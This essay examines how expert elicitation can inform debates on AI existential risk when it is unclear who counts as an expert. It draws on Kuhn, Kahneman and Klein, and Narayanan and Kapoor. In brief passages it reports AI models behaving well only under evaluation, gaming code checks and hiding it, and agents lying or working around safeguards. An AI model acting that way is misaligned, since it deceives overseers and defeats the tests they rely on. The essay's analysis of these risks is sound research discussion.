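# Expert elicitation and AI risk when it is unclear who the experts are

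## Why debates about AI risk depend on expert judgement

Expert elicitation means collecting judgements from knowledgeable people by a set procedure, usually because data are lacking. The judgements may be probabilities, rankings or explanations. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes the aim as "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process". He has run many such studies on climate and energy, and warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. It is justified when a decision has to be made before the research can be done.

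Expert elicitation developed in systems theory and decision analysis in the mid-twentieth century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US Environmental Protection Agency, among others, have since used it, as Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) recount in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*. They see its results as a temporary summary of limited knowledge, on which governments can base policy until more research is available.

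Sea-level rise is a typical case. Coastal planners need to know how much water the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica may add to the oceans by 2100. But models of the ice sheets predict poorly, and the satellite record covers only about 25 years, too short to separate natural fluctuation from a lasting trend. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, therefore asked 22 specialists. Each specialist gave ranges for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge under set amounts of warming, and the researchers gave more weight to those who had done well on test questions with known answers. For a world 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, the combined median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 cm to sea level by 2100, with a one-in-twenty chance of more than 178 cm. Adding the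 other sources of sea-level rise took the upper figure past two metres, and the researchers recommended that planners prepare for that.

A probability of this kind measures how strongly a person believes something, given the evidence they have. It is not arbitrary because, as Morgan points out, it has to obey the laws of probability and should match the observed frequency when there is plenty of evidence about identical repeated events. Catastrophic risk from AI involves no such repeated events, so there is no observed frequency to match.

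### Why frequencies cannot settle the size of the risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. With AI, the central worry is that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Participants in the debate often state their P(doom), an informal name for their personal probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

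Aviation regulators can set aircraft designers a numerical safety target, which is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts this with research on AI alignment, the problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of very capable systems compatible with human values. Alignment researchers have no accident statistics and no well-defined list of ways these systems can fail, and the systems keep changing.

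A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that AI risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe were *p* in every year, and the years were independent, the chance of *n* years without one would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten years, that chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.26, so a decade without a catastrophe would rule out, at the usual level of confidence, only annual risks above roughly one in four. Even this overstates what the record can show about future risk, because next year's systems will differ from last year's. No record could include human extinction either, because nobody would be left to write it down.

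Researchers also cannot push the world to the point of failure to see what happens. They can test AI models, but Navaie gives two reasons why such tests don't settle how great the risk from AI is. A capable model might behave well only while it is being evaluated, so passing a test could itself be a symptom of the problem. People can also use a general-purpose model in an effectively unlimited number of ways, so no finite set of tests can establish its overall failure rate.

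Evidence about AI risk comes from experiments on current models and arguments about later ones. Nobody has a rule for turning that evidence into a probability, so someone has to use judgement. Outsiders often have to take the underlying research on trust as well. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. The study was small and had a single coder, but even the upper end of its confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28 per cent.

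### Fields before their first paradigm

People also rely on expert testimony about bridges and vaccines, usually without much trouble deciding whose testimony counts. Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific maturity in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, helps to explain why, and why AI risk may be different. By "paradigm", Kuhn means an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that a community accepts as the model for its further work. Researchers learn from it which problems to take up and which methods to use.

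Before Newton, the study of light had no shared model. Some writers thought light was particles given off by bodies, others a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others an interaction between the medium and something the eye emits. Each school emphasized the observations its own theory explained best, and used ad hoc fixes to explain the rest or left them for later. Because the schools had no common methods or list of things to explain, every author started again from the foundations and wrote as much to argue with the other schools as to explain light.

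The study of electricity followed the same pattern in the early eighteenth century. One group treated attraction as fundamental and dismissed repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Another treated both as equally fundamental. Others thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors, and they had trouble explaining both attraction and repulsion. Several of them tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than anything else to persuade the field to accept his theory.

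The rivals had lacked an agreed test of success. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution", in a passage that *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) reproduces, and adds that these debates do more to define schools than to produce agreement. Such a field is pre-paradigmatic. It can still make progress, but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, its researchers spend much of their intellectual energy arguing about fundamentals.

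Credentials also depend on a test of skill, which AI risk lacks. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, another chapter of the same book, Kuhn compares the everyday problems of a mature science to jigsaw puzzles. Researchers can assume that a solution exists, and shared rules limit what counts as one. Colleagues therefore treat a solution as proof of the researcher's skill, and blame a failure on the researcher rather than on nature. A doctorate or a chair in such a field is, more or less, a record of puzzles solved under rules that everyone accepts. Kuhn contrasts these puzzles with problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, which may have no solution and so cannot test skill in the same way. Keeping a superhuman AI system under control looks more like these problems than like a puzzle.

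Where a field lacks shared rules, a title mainly shows that one school thinks well of the person who holds it. The French researcher Nollet was the most influential figure in the study of electricity in continental Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. He lived to see himself almost the last of his sect, according to his rival Franklin, whom Kuhn quotes. An elicitation around 1750 that ranked people by standing would have given Nollet's judgement a great deal of weight.

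Research on AI risk resembles these early fields in several ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three things that researchers mean by "alignment": that a system reliably does what its users want, that its use does not worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue its own aims against human interests and escape human control. These goals can conflict, so researchers can disagree about what counts as success. A researcher worried about misinformation would see a chatbot that makes fewer false statements as progress, but a researcher worried about AI takeover may object that the same work makes the system more competent without making it safer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly describes the study of models' inner workings as still lacking good answers about which goals to pursue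 and how to grade results.

Forecasters are no more united. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Language models largely drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under the researchers' direction.

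Machine learning, the parent discipline, has common benchmarks and a working system of peer review, so a credential in it is evidence of expertise, though it may not be the expertise needed to judge AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 63 per cent of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources or their own survival. It also reports that 58 per cent were unfamiliar with another basic term, scalable oversight, which refers to ways of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Familiarity with such concepts was associated with respondents' views of the risk, and the survey's author suggests that scepticism may stem more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises.

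That may be so, but people's existing views could also influence what they read. People who find the premises far-fetched have little reason to read a literature that builds on them, and knowing a school's vocabulary is partly a sign of belonging to it. An organiser who admitted only people who know the terms might therefore select members of one school of thought when trying to select experts.

### The argument for eliciting anyway

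All this might seem a reason to give up on elicitation. A reader drew the opposite conclusion in a comment on a post by David Manheim, which discussed how to gather expert views for MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks, a project that diagrams the hypotheses behind disagreements about AI risk). The comment runs to a few sentences, and its writer professed to be very unsure about all of it. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

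1. AI risk depends on expert testimony more than many other fields do. (*Disputable.*)
2. The study of AI risk is pre-paradigmatic. (*Disputable in part.*)
3. In a pre-paradigmatic field it is unclear who the experts are.
4. A map of what researchers believe would give people better grounds for discussing the risk. (*Disputable.*)
5. Such a map would not settle the questions directly.
6. Elicitation is therefore more pressing in this field, not less. (*Disputable as an inference.*)

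AI risk is hard to compare precisely with other fields. Planners concerned about sea-level rise also relied on the judgement of 22 experts, but those experts could reason from measurements and physical models, and the organisers could check them with test questions. Testimony about AI risk has less of this support, and in that sense debates about it seem to depend more on expert judgement. A critic could answer that many of the arguments about AI risk are public and not very technical, so a careful reader can weigh them without deferring to anybody. This is truer of the general arguments than of claims about how training shapes a model, which few readers can judge.

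The label "pre-paradigmatic" only partly fits alignment research. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note that applies the term to alignment, acknowledges that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems that need a theory, even though they lack agreed concepts and methods. Kuhn himself called his account schematic and thought that fields seldom mature suddenly. Philosophers have attacked other parts of his theory, especially the claim that successive paradigms share no common measure, but the commenter's argument relies only on the observation that people who disagree about standards of success will also disagree about who has met them.

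The inference to urgency is the step most open to challenge. If nobody can tell who the experts are, a survey may just make guesswork look scientific. Morgan holds that elicitation requires some people to have predictive expertise on the topic, and he grows more doubtful as questions move away from well-validated models and towards individual and social behaviour. Much of AI risk depends on such behaviour, because it depends on what companies and governments will do. The commenter claims only that a record of experts' beliefs would improve the discussion, not that the experts can predict. The comment offers no evidence for the claim about discussion, but it is plausible, since people easily talk past one another when "alignment" has three meanings. Widely quoted figures could equally entrench existing disagreements, however. Whether the argument succeeds depends a good deal on the purpose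 of the study.

### What a study can aim at

Organisers can use an elicitation to estimate a quantity, describe what a group believes, or find out why its members disagree. They may pursue more than one of these aims at once, but each requires something different from the participants.

To estimate a quantity, as in the sea-level study, the organisers need participants who know enough to predict it. A good estimate is close to the truth, and doubt about who the experts are directly undermines the result.

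A survey that describes a group's views needs a clearly defined population and a fair sample of it. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the organisation AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues, is such a survey. Sarma and colleagues report that its 2023 respondents gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That figure can accurately describe what those authors thought even if the date turns out to be wrong. It is much less reliable as an estimate of the date itself, and it was 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey.

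Finding out why experts disagree takes a different kind of session. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can object when an answer conflicts with another research group's findings. Occasionally the expert has forgotten the work and revises the answer. More often the expert knows it well but discounts it because of doubts about how that group calibrates its instrument, which a probability alone would not show.

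Experts can also judge rival explanations instead of quantities. In a study of ultrafine particles in polluted air, which Knol and colleagues use as an example, participants rated how likely several proposed bodily mechanisms were. For AI risk, the equivalent is a search for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. This search doesn't need a representative sample, as long as it includes every major school of thought, and the organisers can leave open which school is right. The commenter's case for elicitation is most convincing here, because doubt about who the experts are matters least for this aim. However, the study may not produce a single figure to quote.

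Knol and colleagues divide the work of an elicitation into seven steps, from characterising the uncertainty to reporting the results, and expect organisers to circle back between them. When the existence and identity of the experts are themselves in dispute, a study has to make its choices in roughly this order:

1. Which of the three aims it serves, and for which question.
2. Whether anybody has knowledge that bears on that question.
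3. Which groups to ask, and on what grounds a person belongs to them.
4. Whether to trust some participants more than others because of their past accuracy.
5. How to recruit people and word the questions.
6. Whether to combine the answers into one figure or leave them separate.
7. How to record the reasons behind disagreements.
8. What readers may conclude from the results.

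## Deciding whether there is any expertise to elicit

Before asking for an estimate, an organiser has to find out whether anybody is in a position to give one. Morgan raises this caution first in a talk that draws on his 2014 paper about the use and abuse of elicitation in public policy. He points out that people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little or no basis for predicting anything about it. For example, a scholar might be able to explain every financial crisis of the past century and have no idea when the next one will come.

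Morgan also asks for numbers instead of words such as "likely", which mean different things to different people. He describes an exercise in which senior members of the EPA's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to such words. The lowest probability members would call "likely" spanned four orders of magnitude.

Morgan also cautions that people judge how probable an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and that they stay too close to the first figure they think of. He illustrates the remedy with a colleague who has often driven to the airport. The colleague first says that the drive takes 45 minutes at most. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers an hour-long drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65 minutes. The question works because the colleague can recall past drives, whereas nobody has past cases of human extinction to recall.

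Overconfidence persists even in mature sciences. For more than two decades, the official uncertainty range for the speed of light did not include the value that physicists now accept. Morgan adds that a good interview protocol takes considerable time and care and several rounds of revision.

### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have tried to explain why experience makes some professionals reliable and others merely confident. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that the task matters more than earlier research had recognised. It found good performance among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The successful groups mostly judged things rather than human behaviour. They also tended to repeat the same task, get feedback and agree with their colleagues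 about what to look at.

Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain regular cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock traders don't meet the first, because any public information that predicts a share's price should already have changed the price.

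Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and gave them the disease because he didn't wash his hands between patients. A model that behaves well only under evaluation could mislead its developer similarly, because each evaluation it passed would strengthen the developer's trust in a method that isn't working.

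Skill in one part of a job need not extend to the rest. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and regard it as normal. People also cannot tell from their own confidence whether an intuition comes from skill. An organiser therefore has to ask whether a person is an expert on the particular question, and the person's confidence is not enough to settle this.

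Both conditions concern intuition, however, and a researcher may reach a view on AI risk by explicit argument. Failing the test removes a reason to trust the researcher's hunches, but it does not count against the argument, which other people can examine for themselves.

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) examines when to trust expert judgements about major accidents, which are too rare for past statistics to be a good guide. It considers three possible advantages of experts: private information, an understanding of causes, and a general skill at forecasting. Private information helps less than one might expect. In one experiment, insurance underwriters who worked with data on death rates judged those rates only slightly better than lay people did. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight, but only where the causal mechanism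 is local and well understood. Engineers can calculate how a loaded structure will behave. Climate scientists can model how a given rate of carbon emissions will affect temperatures, but predicting how governments will respond is a very different task.

Rae and Alexander's discussion of safety-critical systems is especially relevant to AI. Official standards set target failure rates so low that nobody could demonstrate them, so the people who estimate the risk never learn whether they were right. Rae and Alexander argue that an expert who gives such an estimate is, in practice, endorsing the design and the process behind it. A P(doom) estimate might similarly express how much the expert trusts the way companies develop AI.

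### Three questions about AI

These tests give different results for different questions about AI, such as how well models will score next year on a benchmark (a standard test of ability), whether a training method will fail in a way researchers already know about, and whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Test | Next year's benchmark scores | A known failure of a training method | Extinction by 2100 |
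|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan: does anyone's knowledge support prediction? | Yes, from past scores and unreleased models | Yes, for methods close to those already tried | Doubtful, since much depends on companies and governments |
| Shanteau: is the task repetitive, with feedback and agreed cues? | Mostly, though the tests and models change | Largely, since researchers can repeat the experiment | No |
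| Kahneman and Klein: are there regular cues and prompt, clear feedback? | Fairly regular, with an answer within a year | Often, within one generation of models | No |
| Rae and Alexander: do people understand a local mechanism? | Only in part, so forecasters lean on trends | Partly, and better than for the other two | No |

Expertise is easiest to find in forecasting benchmark scores. Forecasters get a clear answer within a year and can try again, and staff at AI companies may have seen results that nobody else has. Their forecasts can be good even though no theory derives a model's score from its design. The main weakness of these forecasts is that a sudden change in training methods could break the trend they rely on.

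For the training question, suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of automatic checks. Researchers know that a model may learn to pass the checks without solving the problem. Someone who has run many such experiments can look at a new set of checks and predict where the model will cheat, and a trial run will show whether the prediction was right. This is close to the local causal knowledge that Rae and Alexander describe. The researcher's expertise becomes less reliable as models differ more from those the researcher has studied, and if a model can hide its cheating, trial runs will also be a less reliable test of the predictions.

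Extinction by 2100 meets nearly none of the conditions for expert forecasting. The event has no precedent, the answer may be decades away, and the outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Their conclusion that the task is impossible because history is too complex is stronger than this evidence supports, since a tie between experts and novices shows only that the expertise added nothing. Some forecasters also have good records on political questions over shorter periods. Still, the result gives an organiser little reason to expect that a career in AI research equips anyone to forecast the rest of the century.

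### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply such doubts to government policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a state must justify to people any restriction of their freedom, so it must also justify any forecast that supports the restriction. They know of three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective judgement.

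Induction requires a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question. Car insurers have a good one in the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every reference class is imperfect to some degree, but they consider the problem extreme for AI extinction. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths caused by AI so far are no better a guide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that a trend drawn from them would probably imply a very low risk, but it would describe current technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

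Deduction can work without a close precedent. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, yet scientists can estimate the risk. They extrapolate how often large impacts happen from thousands of observed small ones, and they use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that a machine with human abilities would need about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that were right, it would only help predict when such a machine might arrive, not whether people could control it.

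Narayanan and Kapoor regard a subjective probability without either basis as a guess. They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, generalists with proven records of accurate short-range forecasts. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, without quantitative models. Even one person's figures can be hard to interpret. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and also as putting the existential threat at more than 50 per cent, with no date.

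Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent forecasting record is little evidence of skill with rare events, so it may not justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G never states a figure below 1 per cent, and so would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If each answers a different set of questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that F gets the better score under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts.

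This is because F and G differ on very few questions. If G's minimum is *ε* (here 0.01), only a fraction *ε* of events have true probabilities below it. F's average advantage on those events is also on the order of *ε*, so its advantage averaged over all questions is on the order of *ε*². Chance variation in the average score over *N* questions shrinks only as 1/√*N*, so distinguishing the advantage from chance takes on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ questions, or a hundred million.

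This figure depends heavily on giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical except where the true probability is below 1 per cent, and most of the chance variation cancels out. The required number of questions then falls to the order of 1/*ε*², or about 100,000 once the constants are included. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events rare enough to matter, so an organiser could ask just those. Testing people on rare events is therefore hard but not hopeless. A harder problem is that skill at predicting events such as rare floods or bank failures may not carry over to AI, which is the reference-class problem again.

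Two readers raise further difficulties in comments below the essay. One asks whether the uncertainty also applies to arguments against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about a risk they consider too uncertain to estimate. The other points out that the probability of extinction depends on what people do to prevent it. For asteroids, one can estimate the risk by assuming that nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because companies build the systems and try to make them controllable as part of the same work. Two respondents could agree about the technology and still give different figures because they make different assumptions about how people will respond to it.

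Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, where a good record is evidence of future accuracy, but they object that the measurable milestones often mean little. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy. An organiser who includes only questions that experts can answer may therefore collect forecasts that are of no use to policymakers.

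### Guesses that policy makes anyway

In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on the ESPAI's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to the charge that AI researchers have no valid technical basis for their predictions and gives two reasons for surveying them anyway.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers shows that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk. People have often assumed or said that none are, which would be reassuring if it were true. The median probability the researchers gave for human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Even if they are all wrong about the future, the survey is still evidence that they are worried, unless their answers misrepresented their views.

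Her second reason is that policy depends on guesses anyway. A government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. Grace argues that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide.

"Better" could mean more open or more accurate. A stated guess is more open, since others can challenge it. It is more accurate only if the respondents know something relevant that the official does not, and the tests above give little reason to think they do about extinction by 2100. Grace concedes most of this. She says the researchers' answers are probably not a reliable forecast, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis, instead of acting on the exact numbers. Her main disagreement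 with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore about whether publishing the numbers does more good than harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply report researchers' combined figures.

Some decisions don't need an exact estimate of the risk. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, gave no estimate of his own but said that a catastrophe was plausible enough to prepare for whether one put it at 5, 50 or 90 per cent. But all three figures are high. Someone who put the risk at one in a million could reasonably refuse to spend much on it, so Christiano's argument still relies on a judgement that the risk is not tiny. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but notes that analysts need not ask for it as probabilities.

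### Whether the field is still pre-paradigmatic

The earlier argument for elicitation assumes that the study of AI risk is pre-paradigmatic. If the field were maturing quickly, its experts would become easier to identify and some of these difficulties would ease.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives reasons to think it might. She doesn't use Kuhn's term, and she agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that arguments about superintelligence are speculative and that society has good reason to treat speculation differently from established science. But she notes that people used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and all three have since happened. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Cotra thinks they have a chance of reaching a consensus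 firm enough to support serious technical standards in time, though she expects the evidence to be much weaker than it is for climate change or tobacco.

One of her own examples shows that even the randomised trial, about as widely accepted a method as science has, can quickly stop working when the technology changes. In 2025 the evaluation group METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools appeared to slow software developers down slightly. The method failed when METR tried to study newer tools, because some developers dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on to avoid the risk of doing their usual work without AI.

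Others see less progress. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. Much of what a paradigm provides is agreement on what to measure and how, and Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, describe an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

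In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) is more pessimistic than Cotra about timing. He does not expect researchers to settle several of the most fundamental debates about AI's future and safety until it is too late to change course. Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He does not claim that this figure is precise, and uses it to convey that those debates remain open.

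If Irving is right, the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require will come too late to be useful. Researchers can learn from each new model, but the most important lesson would come from the first system able to overpower people, and they might not get a second attempt. A decade of work in the field, such as Irving's own, would then make someone well informed about AI without training their judgement on the central question.

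Irving's 50 per cent is also an odd thing to elicit. An asteroid specialist who gives a probability is reporting the result of a calculation. Irving's figure reflects his view of AI's likely capabilities and motives and of how people will act, but it also stands for unresolved arguments. A survey would record both as the same kind of answer unless respondents also explained what their numbers meant.

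Irving agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can estimate the risk precisely. But Irving wants a pause in AI development now, while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on it. Their dispute is partly about who bears the burden of proof when evidence is missing, and a more accurate panel of forecasters would not resolve that.

These views suggest that the field has matured unevenly. Researchers increasingly agree on facts about how current models misbehave and can recognise good work on that subject, but they have no comparable standard for judging claims about systems that don't yet exist.

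### From unclear expertise to urgency

The commenter on Manheim's post inferred that elicitation becomes more pressing when it is unclear who the experts are. For a study that estimates a quantity, it becomes less pressing, as an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and then learns that a panel of experts is alarmed. If the panel has predictive skill, it might be alarmed 60 per cent of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. Alarm is then three times as likely in the first case, so the reader should raise the estimate from 5 to about 14 per cent. A panel without skill might be alarmed 40 per cent of the time in either case, and its alarm should not change the estimate. A reader who thinks the panel is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled should raise the estimate to only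 about 8 per cent.

The more doubtful the expertise, the less the panel's answer is worth as evidence. Asking more people from the same community does not remove the doubt, because if one panel lacks predictive skill, the next probably does too. The need for an estimate may well grow as other evidence becomes scarcer, but the scarcity does not make the panel more skilled. If skilled predictors exist and nobody has identified them, the urgent task is to find a way to test people's predictive skill.

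The inference works much better for a study that describes beliefs. When outsiders cannot tell whom to trust, they are likely to rely on whoever is most prominent and may badly misjudge what the rest of the field believes. The more confused they are, the more a fair description of the field's beliefs can correct. Grace gives the example of the claim that nobody in AI is worried.

An organiser who still wants to say something about extinction could break the question into parts that come closer to passing the tests. Rae and Alexander find mixed evidence on whether this improves forecasts. Smaller questions let specialists answer what they know best, and errors in the answers may cancel out. But the organiser may break the question down wrongly, and specialists know something about how the problem fits together, so it makes sense to let the participants propose the parts. Alignment researchers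 could then say whether a particular safeguard would still work in the next generation of models, and people who study regulation could say how governments might respond if it failed. The organiser can publish these answers without multiplying them into a single P(doom), which would require knowing how all the parts combine.

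## Choosing whom to ask

The organiser of an elicitation on AI risk is a novice in most of the subjects it covers. Splitting the question of extinction into smaller questions makes it easier to answer, but the organiser still has to find people who know about each one, and usually cannot check their claims about neural networks, epidemics or export controls. When two of these people contradict each other, the organiser needs a way to judge which to trust, or at least which to invite.

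### Judging experts from outside

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert too. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and can apply them to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it but may be wrong about the main question. For AI risk, an organiser can at best confirm expertise in the weaker sense, because an interview can show that someone knows the arguments about loss of control but not that they have drawn the right conclusion from them.

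Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. All five become harder to use when the field itself is in dispute.

A novice can rarely judge an expert's technical premises, but may notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other has no reply. Making this comparison requires some agreement about what counts as a reply. A machine learning researcher may dismiss a thought experiment about superintelligence as no evidence at all, and a safety researcher may dismiss tests on current models as irrelevant to far more capable ones. Each will then think the other has left the main point unanswered. The novice could instead try to settle the issue directly, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes this as extremely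 unpromising because training gives experts a significant advantage.

Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems if they copy one another. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H. How far this should move a novice depends on how much likelier their agreement is when H is true than when it is false, and that ratio splits into two factors:

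P(X and Y believe H | H) / P(X and Y believe H | not H) = [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

If Y agrees with X just as often when H is false as when it is true, the last factor equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. In the earlier example, one skilled panel's alarm raised a reader's estimate from 5 to about 14 per cent. A second, equally skilled and independent panel that is also alarmed should raise it to about 32 per cent. Panels that merely follow the first should leave it at 14 per cent, however many there are.

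One expert's agreement with another still counts, even if the two aren't completely independent, when the first has examined the second's reasons and would have rejected bad ones. But outsiders can rarely tell whether researchers who share forums, funders and reading lists have done this.

Credentials raise the same difficulty. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, in which established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs those authorities consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning and a fellowship in AI safety show the approval of different authorities, and a novice has no neutral body to ask whose approval matters more.

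As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because any colleague the organiser might consult has it too. For instance, a research community might habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders to win funding. Critics could say this of AI safety researchers, who could reply that the AI industry profits if people think its products are safe.

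Goldman thinks past accuracy may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check an astronomer's prediction. Nobody could check a prediction of human extinction this way, so an organiser would have to rely on the forecaster's record on other questions.

### Contributing to a field and conversing in it

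Goldman ties expertise to truth, whereas the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, tie it to experience. Their main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. The farmers knew a lot about how sheep graze and how rainwater moves across that land. Government scientists needed this knowledge but were reluctant to accept it because the farmers had no scientific qualifications. Collins and Evans say the farmers had contributory expertise, meaning enough knowledge to add to the work of a field.

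Interactional expertise is the ability to hold a technical conversation with specialists without being able to do their work. Collins has it in gravitational-wave physics, which he has studied as a sociologist since 1972. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins, 2018) describes a test in which he and a physicist answered the same technical questions and other physicists tried to tell whose answers were whose. Collins did better than the physicist.

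An elicitation on AI risk needs both people who contribute to a field and people who can converse in it without contributing. Only contributors can supply new knowledge about how training shapes a model or how a ministry handles an emergency. But they may not understand one another. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge as long as one of them, or an intermediary, can converse in the other's field. An interviewer who has spent a year among alignment researchers could explain the researchers' question to a specialist in epidemics and notice when the specialist has misunderstood it.

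Collins and Evans also hold that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialisms. A famous machine learning researcher is speaking as a member of the public when giving a view on whether governments would shut down a dangerous system in time. Organisers who invite people for their general eminence will collect many such answers.

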